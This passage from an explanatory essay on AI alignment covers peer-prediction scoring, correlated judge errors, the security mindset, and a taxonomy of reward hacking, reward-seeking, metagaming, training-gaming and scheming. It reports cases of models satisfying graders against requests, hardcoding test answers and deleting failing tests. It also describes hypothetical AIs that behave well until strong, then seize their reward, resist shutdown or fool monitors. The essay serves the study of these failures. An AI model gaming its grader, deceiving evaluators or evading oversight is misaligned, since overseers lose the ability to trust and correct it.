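These results are encouraging for countering deception, but they provide little evidence about gaming. Some of the deceptive models were following a prompt, and one had learned to mislead people during ordinary training with human feedback. None was optimizing for its peer-prediction score. The training run also used a fixed collection of answers, so the model could not try new ones and discover something like the length trick. The proof that honest answers score best assumes that each model's answer is its only private information, an assumption Gao and colleagues had shown to be critical.

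Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not a group that colludes. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four models in a group were deceptive. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest models generally still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

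*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer scores without retraining any model. Three 7-billion-weight models judge whether a fourth model's answers are correct, and a rule related to the multi-task rule scores each judge against the others. Over ten rounds, the software shifts each judge's probabilities towards verdicts that score well. The majority verdict then reached 70.7% accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. The best single judge had scored 62.7% at the start, so the group did more than copy its strongest member. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

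### Copies that make the same mistakes

Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that once the true answer is fixed, one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's. They justify this by saying that the judges run separately. But judges that learned the same errors in training will repeat them even when run separately. Two of the three judges derive from the Qwen family, and one of them is the same model that wrote the answers.

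Many studies have found shared errors among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two related Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, though they have no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

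If two raters are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the two teachers this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, which raises their score for honest marking from 0.18 to 0.18 + 0.32ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine. The table applies these figures to the teachers, assuming they are equally likely to pass a bad essay and to fail a good one.

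| Correlation between errors | Score when both are right 80% of the time | Accuracy that independent raters would need for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 80% |
| 0.21 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.39 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |

Two raters who make identical errors get the top score no matter how often they are wrong, provided they pass half the essays. Copies of a language model usually score lower because their output is partly random. A principal who compared groups of models by their peer scores could still easily prefer a group of near-copies to a more accurate but more varied group.

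The rule still gives each copy a reason to report its own judgment if the others do, since its judgment is the best available guide to what they will report. But the score no longer measures how good the judgment is. Copies also make the assumption about collusion harder to defend. An equilibrium protects against one agent changing strategy while the others keep theirs, but if one copy works out that going by length scores higher, the others may well reach the same conclusion from the same prompt.

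Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. A panel of k judges with an average correlation of ρ carries about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which gives 2.2 for the panel of nine and 3.5 for the panel of ten. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

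Pairing models from different companies did little to reduce the false claims that both accepted in a study by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often each model was wrong mattered more than which family it came from.

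Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no known answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check alone could establish that at least 11% were. The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as both being right. If models are trained to answer such pairs consistently, they rarely contradict themselves, so the check finds almost nothing however many errors they share.

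## Security mindset: designing measures against a search for their flaws

Peer-prediction rules reward honest marking if raters can only judge quality or guess, but raters who go by length break that assumption. Computer security specialists have long dealt with people who look for such gaps. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) explains that these specialists think about how to make a thing fail, while engineers think about how to make it work. For example, SmartWater is a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, and Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

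In that example, the mark is the measure and ownership is the goal. The mark normally indicates ownership because only owners bother to apply the liquid, but a thief could apply it just as easily.

Some commenters objected that good engineers plan for failure too. Another replied that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as a flood that softens the ground under a building, while security professionals plan for someone who causes a failure on purpose.

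### Random tests and deliberate search

Suppose an AI judge marks essays, and an essay fools it only if six features, such as the opening phrase and the number of headings, are all set correctly. Each feature has ten options, so one combination in a million works. If a developer tests the judge on 10,000 random essays, her chance of seeing even one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

She would need about three million tests for a 95% chance.

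An author who can submit drafts and see their scores may do far better. If each correct feature raises the score a little, he can change one feature at a time, keep whichever option scores best, and reach the winning combination within 55 drafts. But if the score doesn't change until all six are right, it can't show him which features to keep. Trying 10,000 different combinations then gives him a 1% chance of finding the winning one, the same as the developer's.

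Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a site about AI alignment, gives an example of how useful such hints can be to an attacker. A program compares a typed password with the stored one, character by character, and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first letter therefore takes very slightly longer to fail. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters, but an attacker who times the replies can work out one letter at a time, with at most 520 different guesses. Repeating each guess a million times to average out network delays would take at most 520 million attempts, which may be practical. The program's builder had correctly proved that it could only ever answer "Yep" or "Nope", but the proof didn't cover how long the answer took.

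Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. A one-kilobyte input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible values. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make a program misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might still find one. Yudkowsky adds that the optimization matters more than the adversary, because any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined.

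A measure's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. The judge in the example is wrong about only one random essay in a million, but once the author has found the trick, the judge is wrong about every essay he submits. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) similarly argues that standard tests of reinforcement learning agents can create a false sense of safety because they are inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures. It recommends that testers search for these failures deliberately.

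A search for flaws that finds nothing may only mean that the searcher wasn't good enough. Arbital quotes Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, about a cipher he devised as a student in the early 1970s. He thought no government could break it, but years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

### Relying on fewer assumptions

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. *Ordinary paranoia* is the ability to imagine attacks and block each one. The rarer skill is to find the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesign the system so that it no longer needs them.

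Suppose a company worries that a thief will read its file of customer passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the machine. But the machine can still recover the passwords, so a thief might trick it into doing so. A thief who can read one hidden file can also probably read another, so seven hidden keys would not be seven times as safe. It is better to store only a *hash* of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The machine hashes whatever a customer types and compares the result with the stored hash, so someone who steals the whole file still has no password to type in.

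Adding judges to a panel may provide little extra protection, since a trick that fools one judge often fools the others. Similarly, an education ministry that scans answer sheets for suspicious corrections is guarding against a form of cheating it has already imagined. If it collects the sheets before any teacher can touch them, it no longer has to rely on its software to recognize cheating, though it does have to trust the collectors.

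People with the rarer skill also take harmless oddities seriously. Some companies used to send automatic emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, including some with bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. MIRI's dialogue recommends treating any such anomaly as evidence that a belief about the system is false, whether or not anyone can exploit it yet. The "null models" that win comparisons by giving the same text every time are such an anomaly. No honest competitor would submit that text, but its success means the AI judge isn't measuring what its designers think it measures.

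### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know a cipher's design, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive, while a key is short, random and easy to change.

Measures that depend on a secret formula violate the principle. Suppose a lender scores applicants by a secret weighted sum of ten features plus a constant. Someone who can submit test applications and see the exact scores can work out the formula from eleven well-chosen applications, which give eleven equations for the eleven unknowns. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant allows that secret measures may work against ordinary adversaries but doubts that they would work against superintelligent ones.

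The principle still allows some secrets. The ministry can publish its syllabus and marking rules and keep only this year's questions secret. A health regulator can announce that it will audit 5% of records, then choose them at random after the hospitals submit them. If a hospital falsifies 50 records, the auditors have a 92% chance of picking at least one, and knowing the method doesn't help the hospital choose which records to falsify.

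A random key is not enough by itself. To catch reviewers who used AI, ICML hid a randomly chosen pair of phrases in each paper, but a reviewer who knew the method could delete the hidden text without knowing which phrases to look for. Extra complexity can also make a design weaker. Arbital gives the example of the German Enigma cipher machine, which gained a part in 1926 that sent each letter back through its wheels. As a result, the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

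### Why a patch leads to the next exploit

A principal that discovers a trick usually bans it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why the agent may then do something almost identical. The agent chose the trick because it scored better than any other option the agent had thought of. Similar acts usually score almost as well, so the best remaining option is likely to be one of them. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that the replacement may be just as dangerous.

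Suppose honest work scores 6 and a trick has a thousand variants, with scores evenly spaced from 9.000 down to 8.001. Banning the best remaining variant lowers the agent's top score by a thousandth of a point. After 999 bans, the last variant still scores about two points more than honest work.

Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that wants to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. Its programmers penalize that, so it considers cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on their list, then paying people to administer heroin, then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it. Once they penalize the campaign too, it goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish, until it becomes more intelligent and thinks of altering people's brains directly. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch has worked, because the AI may not have thought of the next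 option yet.

The pattern depends on three conditions. The agent must be searching for any way to achieve a result, so that it looks for another when one is blocked. There must be too many possible actions for the principal to check them all. The principal must also be unable to specify exactly what it wants. Chess programs don't need endless patches of this kind, because the rules define a win exactly.

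A commenter on the article agrees with the reasoning but doubts that sensible developers would build an AI that maximizes a score and then patch the score. The reply suggests that the real disagreement may be about whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a large range of options.

One alternative to banning bad methods is to allow only approved ones. A ministry that approves revision materials in advance doesn't have to predict the next cramming book. But it keeps good new textbooks out of schools until it approves them.

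### From computer security to AI alignment

Arbital argues that an AI smarter than its designers could find the same kinds of flaws as an attacker just by pursuing its objective, without any ill will. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing what it observes would do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. But the AI could score far higher by building a device that emits encrypted strings of zeros and later reveals the key. The strings look random and won't compress until the AI has the key, which lets it compress them to almost nothing.

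The analogy with security fails in one respect, because developers choose which AI to build, whereas a bank can't choose whether burglars exist. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect the search to fail. They might still cut the AI off from the internet as a fallback, just as engineers build a containment shell around a nuclear reactor that they don't expect to melt down. The article describes following this principle as a major open problem, because useful searches tend to contain harmful ones. A sufficiently capable AI that looks for every way to fetch coffee will also look for ways to stop people from switching it off before it has fetched the coffee.

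### Does training have an opponent?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that the security mindset is a poor guide to giving an AI good values. If a defence stops 99% of new attacks, attackers soon learn to use the ones that work, and the defence becomes almost useless. But if a training method produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time, the training process won't adapt to make the method fail more often. A single training run has a 1% chance of going wrong, whereas an attacker who makes 460 independent attempts against the defence has a 99% chance of getting through at least once.

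Pope accepts that users attack models after release, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he argues that the possibility of training creating such an AI does not put an adversary in the training process. He also doesn't think that good values require perfect resistance to manipulation. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly, but decent people try to stay out of such situations, and an AI that didn't want to be corrupted could take precautions too.

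Pope is right that training isn't trying to defeat anyone, but feedback does guide it. It can reach a rare flaw in a grader, much as the author reached the winning essay, provided that partial steps towards the flaw also raise the score. Training is therefore a harder test of a grader than random inputs, even though it doesn't plan ahead as a human attacker can. The 99% success rate also has to be measured with something other than the training grader, which would count a model that had learned to fool it as a success.

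Another reply is that developers need the security mindset before training starts, when they choose the objective and the data. Whether this is right depends on how many of the plausible choices would produce an AI that works against its developers. If most would, developers have to look for flaws in their plans as an attacker would, but if few would, ordinary engineering care may be enough.

A commenter on Arbital's article separates the worry that developers may get what they optimize for and regret it from the worry that they may get an AI that pursues something else. The commenter finds it reasonable to assume that a system built to maximize something may do so very well, but considers it much more speculative that impressive results from training may come with a malicious superintelligence. The first worry requires only a flawed measure and strong optimization. The second also requires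 training to produce aims that nobody chose, and whether it does so is partly a question for experiments.

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes when a main AI system is likely to exploit a helper system that is used to train or check it. The risk depends on how capable the main system is. It is higher if the helper's output directly trains the main system or if the main system understands its own situation, and lower if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. A reward model is therefore more exposed than a tool that only inspects a model's internal workings, as long as developers don't train the model on the tool's output.

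### Removing the search instead of strengthening the grader

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) argue against building an AI that looks for flaws in its evaluator. They consider a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. If developers succeed in making high ratings the actor's overriding goal, the actor will search for plans that fool the grader, because those can score highest.

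They compare two imaginary children. One cares about working hard and behaving well. The other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two act alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates plans that involve spending time near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near him. In a follow-up, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner (2022) grants that someone else could fool the first child, but points out that this child isn't looking for ways to fool himself.

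One proposed fix is to make the grader more capable as the actor improves, on the theory that checking a plan is easier than making one. Turner and Baker reply that checking isn't necessarily easier when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These figures are his own judgment, not experimental results.

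He allows for exceptions, such as a grader that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else. This grader has nothing to exploit, but the actor can only produce a plan that the developers could have written themselves.

Turner's advice resembles hashing the passwords, since it aims to remove the need for a grader that nobody can fool. One objection is that an AI would outcompete others by searching all possible plans for the highest-rated one. Turner considers such a search wasteful, because the AI has to spend effort protecting its own judgment from the misleading plans it generates.

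He doesn't object to using graders in training, because a reward can shape a model's goals without becoming one of them. His alternative therefore depends on training with an imperfect grader to produce a model like the first child. Developers also need a way to check that it has, and they can't rely on good behaviour early on, because the second child would behave well too. Even if they succeed, they will still need graders that resist attack wherever outsiders choose the inputs, such as when authors submit papers to an AI reviewer.

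## When the trained system models its own evaluator

A language model can form a picture of what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 model that received a request for an odd number. Data attached to the request showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model satisfied the grader instead of following the request. In another task, a model added an irrelevant piece of code because a hidden grading file checked for it.

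Researchers have several terms for this behavior and often conflate them. The table distinguishes the terms, using the example of a model that has to write a program.

| Term | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The behaviour scores well and defeats the purpose of the task | The program prints the answers the tests expect without computing them, a trick that scored well in training |
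| Reward-seeking | The model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards | The model works out what the tests check, and would write a different program if it thought they checked something else |
| Metagaming | The model reasons about grading or oversight outside the task as presented | The task mentions no tests, but the model considers what hidden ones might look for |
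| Training-gaming | The model understands how training works and aims at some part of the process that assigns reward | The model concludes that its score will affect how training changes it, and writes the program to score well |
| Scheming | The model behaves well under evaluation to protect or advance other aims later | The model writes a good program so that its developers will release it with its aims unchanged |

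### What each term adds

Reward hacking needs only a flawed measure and something that exploits it. A program with no concept of a grader, mentioned by Højmark and colleagues, learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly and crashing into targets for points, without finishing the race.

For Højmark and colleagues, reward-seeking is a matter of degree. A model seeks reward to the extent that it has some picture of its grader and lets its beliefs about what will score well guide what it does. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor used after release. "Belief" here means that the model's behaviour would change if its information about the grader changed. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay by Alex Meinke, who supervised that research, more loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward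 and acts accordingly.

A reward-seeker does not have to hack anything. If the tests reward only good programs, it writes good programs. Reward hacking and reward-seeking overlap, but either can occur without the other.

The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's research blog, applies the word to models that reason about feedback or oversight outside a scenario's narrative. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. For example, a version of o3 that was told not to use code for a calculation considered using it anyway, then decided to obey because someone might inspect the conversation.

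A model can seek reward without metagaming, as did the model asked for an odd number, which needed only the information in front of it. A model can also reason about a hidden monitor and then ignore or defy it because it cares about something else.

It is hard to say exactly what counts as metagaming because that depends on what the task's author intended. Two people might send a model the same request for a program. One considers the tests part of the job, while the other plans to run them afterwards and doesn't expect the model to think about them. Thinking about the tests is metagaming only in the second case. But to find out which case it is in, the model has to consider who wrote the request and why, which already takes it outside the scenario.

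*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a training-gamer as an AI that understands its training process and explicitly aims at some part of the process that assigns reward. It is like an engineer who works to get good performance reviews instead of to make good widgets, even if the reviews reward exactly what the company wants. Every training-gamer is a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense. But a model that only tries to please a monitor used after release, and not in training, is a reward-seeker and not a training-gamer.

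Carlsmith defines a schemer as an AI that games its training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. An AI that sought high reward so that its designers would get raises would not be a schemer. The most discussed kind of schemer tries to stop training from changing its goals. In one hypothetical example, developers train a robot to go to point A, but it wants to go to point B. It goes to A throughout training so that its goal won't be changed, then goes to B after training ends.

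By Carlsmith's definition, every schemer is a training-gamer. Under the wider definition in the table, a schemer might not be one. Commenters on Meinke's essay disagreed about a similar point. Meinke had called reward-seeking a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, an older name for scheming. One commenter objected that an AI might deceive people simply because this helped it achieve an unintended goal, without thinking about reward. Another replied that an AI must reason about reward to protect its goals from training, but not if it is only trying to pass a safety test before release. An AI trying only to pass the test would still have to think about an evaluator, so it would be a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' broad sense, but not a training-gamer.

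### Planning ahead and acting on the grader

Another commenter on *Physics of RL* proposed sorting AI systems by whether they plan ahead and whether they treat the grading process as fixed or as part of the world they can change. The commenter imagined someone who wants to be healthier and builds a powerful AI whose reward is calculated from the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps.

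| | Treats grading as fixed | Treats grading as something it can act on |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | The AI behaves well until it is strong enough, then forces the user to exercise forever on pain of death | The AI behaves well until it is strong enough, then seizes the computers that calculate its reward and sets the reward as high as it can |
| **Doesn't plan ahead** | The AI stumbles on a small way to improve the readings without improving health, training reinforces it, and the tricks grow until the AI is threatening the user | The AI stumbles on a way to alter its own reward slightly, training reinforces it, and the AI ends up setting the reward very high and preventing anyone from changing it |

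Both AIs in the bottom row can become as dangerous as those in the top row without ever having a plan. With these two, though, developers might see the problem developing, because training can reinforce each step only after the AI has taken it and been rewarded.

The commenter thought Meinke had blurred the two questions by contrasting an AI that takes actions that lead to high reward with one that thinks about the grading process and optimizes for that. Meinke's contrast also raises the separate question of whether the system represents the grader at all. An AI that treats grading as fixed might study the reward formula, or it might aim for more steps without representing reward. An AI can also interfere with its grader out of habit. A model might delete failing tests because deletion was rewarded in training, without representing that the tests affect its reward. Tampering with a grader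 therefore doesn't alone show that a model is seeking reward.

Reward-seeking does not always lead to harm. Meinke points out that a reward-seeker might behave well in a new situation if it considers what a good reward model would reward there. An AI that gives sensible exercise advice could be a reward-seeker. Meinke also leaves open how a model represents reward. It might represent reward as what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or a number stored in a computer's memory. A model that aims to increase the stored number has the most obvious reason to tamper with it.

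### Reflex or pursuit

Training on rewards can give a model a fixed habit, or it can teach the model to work out what will score well. Suppose every computer used in training has the same security hole, and a model learns the one command that exploits it. After release, the model keeps trying the command on computers without the hole, even after it fails. This is a *reflex*, because the behaviour continues despite evidence that it no longer works. A model in *flexible pursuit* of reward would look for another way in when the command failed. It would stop trying if it learned that the score no longer depended on getting in.

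Pursuit usually takes more reasoning than a reflex does, because the best action depends on the details of the situation. But a model may not write its reasoning down, so a better test is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent suggests the same test. A reflex can still look flexible. For example, a model might tailor its compliments to each user without ever considering whether compliments still earn anything.

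Developers can fix the reflex in this example by blocking one command. A system pursuing a goal would respond to the block by switching to the nearest alternative, as in Arbital's account of why patches fail.

The same model can seek reward on some inputs and not on others. It might do so on tasks that look like training exercises, with a clear goal and a score at the end, but not when a user wants to talk through a design. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input.

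It's unclear how much of today's misbehaviour is reflex. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes models that write the expected test answers into their programs or play down problems in their work. Redwood calls this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but says it increasingly resembles *fitness-seeking*, its term for aims that centre on doing well in training and evaluations.

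### Three hard cases

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of their work, mentions a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The reward was sound, but the training levels gave the agent no reason to learn to collect the coin rather than run right. This is not reward hacking, because the agent collected the coin in training, as its developers intended, and if they move the coin it will run past and earn nothing. It is not reward-seeking either, because the agent has no notion of a grader.

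A model might keep flattering users who have asked it to stop. If it wanted to please them, it would comply. The flattery might be a reflex left over from training in which flattering answers scored well. It might also be reward-seeking, if the model believes that a grader rewards flattery whatever the user says. Ignoring the request is consistent with both explanations, because the request gives the model information about the user, not the grader. An experimenter could test them by convincing the model that graders now penalize flattery. A reward-seeking model would then stop, while a reflex would continue. The experimenter would also have to make clear that users' wishes had not changed, or the model might stop because it inferred that users now dislike flattery.

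Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a safety test in which the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. A model might realize it is being tested but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. This is metagaming, which doesn't require the model to be right about the grader. If the model obeys for that reason, it is also seeking reward, but it isn't reward hacking, because it scores badly. Anyone who looked for reward-seeking only among suspiciously high scores would miss this case.

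### Seeking reward for its own sake or for something else

A *terminal* reward-seeker values the grader's approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one wants it as a means to something else. Carlsmith compares them to an employee who simply likes good performance reviews and one who wants the raise that follows. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, terminal reward-seeking resembles a cobra effect because the reward supplied the motive, while scheming is closer to adversarial misalignment because it serves the agent's own aims.

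What a terminal reward-seeker wants can also vary. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes a model that wants reward over a whole episode (roughly, the set of actions that share a reward) from one that wants only the return on its current action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. If developers give a single reward at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, so the two models behave alike. If γ is 0.5 and the model must choose between 2 points now and 3 points at the next step, taking the 2 points now gives the higher return (2 against 1.5), even though waiting gives the larger total.

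Redwood also describes an *influence-seeker*, which aims to keep shaping the AI's behaviour after training and will give up reward to do so. Unlike a schemer, it seeks this influence for its own sake.

Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers are hard to tell apart while a grader is watching. Suppose the grader rewards a model for doing its work as intended, but the model could use the work to serve a hidden aim. An instrumental reward-seeker values serving the aim now at 5 units and keeping its developers' trust at 100, because that trust lets it serve the aim better later. If the grader catches misconduct with probability p, then by misbehaving the model gains 5 units and loses 100p on average, so it does the work as intended whenever p is above 5%. A terminal reward-seeker also does the work as intended, because it has nothing to gain from the hidden aim and would lose reward if caught,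 and so does a model that sincerely wants to do what its developers intend. If p falls to 1%, only the instrumental reward-seeker misbehaves.

Without a grader, the instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep behaving as a grader would want. The terminal reward-seeker's behavior is less clear, because it has no approval left to seek. Redwood suggests that it might act as though it were still in training, since it can't rule that out.

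A model's own words may not reveal its motive. In an example Carlsmith quotes, someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. A human rater would probably prefer a warm "yes" to a truthful account of stranger motives, so terminal and instrumental reward-seekers alike would say yes. The model's private reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In one transcript, an o3 version wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which sounds like terminal reward-seeking. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that they can't read the reasons for a model's misconduct directly from its written reasoning, and that metagaming may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental.

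Redwood describes an *honest test* for telling reward-seekers from schemers. Developers give an AI real control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated system, and truthfully tell it that they have done so. In theory, an AI that terminally seeks reward on the current episode would set its reward to the maximum at once, because it doesn't care what happens afterwards. A schemer would decline, because it would lose later opportunities if it revealed itself. An influence-seeker would probably decline too, so passing the test by declining doesn't show that an AI is aligned. The test also requires the AI to believe the offer, and it might suspect that its developers will step in as soon as it misbehaves. If developers train an AI to pass honest tests, it may only learn to disbelieve such offers.

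## Why training might favour systems that aim at the grader

Training a model on rewards doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward changes a model's weights so that the computation that led to the reward becomes more likely to run again. That computation may have nothing to do with reward. One of Turner's examples, which Betley (2026) repeats in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, is a robot's habit of grabbing any rubbish near the centre of its view. If the robot later learned that it could set its own reward to the maximum, this habit would not lead it to do so.

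Training could still lead a model to aim for reward. If the model sometimes reasons about what its grader will reward, and those attempts score better, training will reinforce that reasoning as it would any other computation. Some models have begun to reason this way without anyone intending it. In *Physics of RL*, Meinke uses a simple mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning should produce such reasoning and when it should produce high scores without it. At the extreme, a model could score perfectly by memorizing a good action for every training task.

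### Two kinds of attempt

Meinke's model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, according to whether the AI reasons about reward. Let p be the probability that it does, s the average score of the attempts that reason about reward, and l the average score of the others. The expected reward is then

R = ps + (1 − p)l

Meinke calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. The second is "local" because habits that work on one task may be useless on another. The *skill gap* is s − l. A skill's *learnability* is how quickly it improves with practice, and the AI practises each skill only when it makes an attempt that uses it. *Transfer* is how much a change on one task carries over to others. Both skills can transfer, and so can the tendency to reason about reward.

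In the simplest case there is one task and neither skill improves. The share of attempts that reason about reward then follows the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l)

This means that the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by s − l in each unit of time. Suppose attempts that reason about reward succeed 90% of the time, the others succeed 60% of the time, and only 1% of attempts reason about reward at first. The log-odds start at −4.6 and rise by 0.3 per time unit, so they reach zero, where the two kinds are equally common, after about 15 units. (How much training a time unit represents depends on the learning rate.)

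Local skill usually improves too, and reasoning about reward stops spreading if local skill catches up. Suppose the local success rate climbs towards 90%, with the remaining gap halving every 5 time units. Reasoning about reward then levels off at 8% of attempts, because it has lost its advantage by the time it becomes that common. If the gap takes 20 units to halve, the share eventually reaches 98%. In this example, reasoning about reward ends up in the majority of attempts only if the gap takes longer than about 10.6 units to halve.

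Training can also favour a reward-seeking system that has no initial advantage, if its skill improves faster than that of other systems. One commenter on Meinke's essay suggests that thinking about reward might help an AI discover better strategies and apply them elsewhere. But the commenter finds it quite plausible that motives specific to each task would make the best strategies easier to find.

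### How much protection rarity gives

The research group Geodesic analysed a related model with a different learning rule. In that model, the size of each update depends on how much better than average a strategy scores and how often the AI samples it. A rare strategy therefore becomes more common very slowly at first.

The difference between the rules matters to a developer who hopes to keep reward-seeking rare. If the starting share in the example is 0.1% instead of 1%, it takes about 23 time units to reach one half under the replicator equation, instead of 15. Under Geodesic's rule, the same change makes the wait more than nine times as long.

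The rules also differ when two strategies earn the same reward. The replicator equation keeps the ratio between their shares constant, while under Geodesic's rule the strategy that starts out more common gets larger updates and eventually takes over. Geodesic applies this to two motives that produce the same behaviour in training, a wish to help the user and a wish for reward. Training scores are the same whichever motive comes to dominate, and AIs with different motives behave differently only in new situations.

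Training may still lead an initially honest AI to cheat if cheating scores better. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts solve 80% of the problems and a hack always works. If the AI starts out unlikely to hack, it first learns to do the work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to the hack.

Some evidence suggests that equations of this kind can describe real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a rule like the replicator equation, with a behaviour's advantage measured in standard deviations of the rewards for answers to the same prompt. The researchers fitted a single learning constant to one run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. With the same constant and measurements taken before training, they also predicted whether a misbehaviour would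 spread or shrink under different reward functions. These results concern behaviours that a developer can observe and count, which is harder to do with motives.

A trait can spread even if it does nothing to raise the score. If an AI mentions its grader mostly when it thinks for a long time, and only the long thinking improves its answers, mentions of the grader will still become more common because they accompany good answers. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a version of the Price equation, another result from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward. For a trait that is either present or absent, this is p(1 − p)(s − l), the same as the replicator equation. Their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during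 training.

### The argument from varied training

Training reinforces a task-specific habit only on the tasks where it works, but working out what the grader wants might help on almost any task. Meinke therefore suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose the AI trains on many tasks like the one above, where local skill halves the gap every 5 time units. Local skills don't transfer, but when the log-odds of reasoning about reward increase on one task, a tenth of that increase carries over to each of the others. The reward-seeking success rate stays at 90%.

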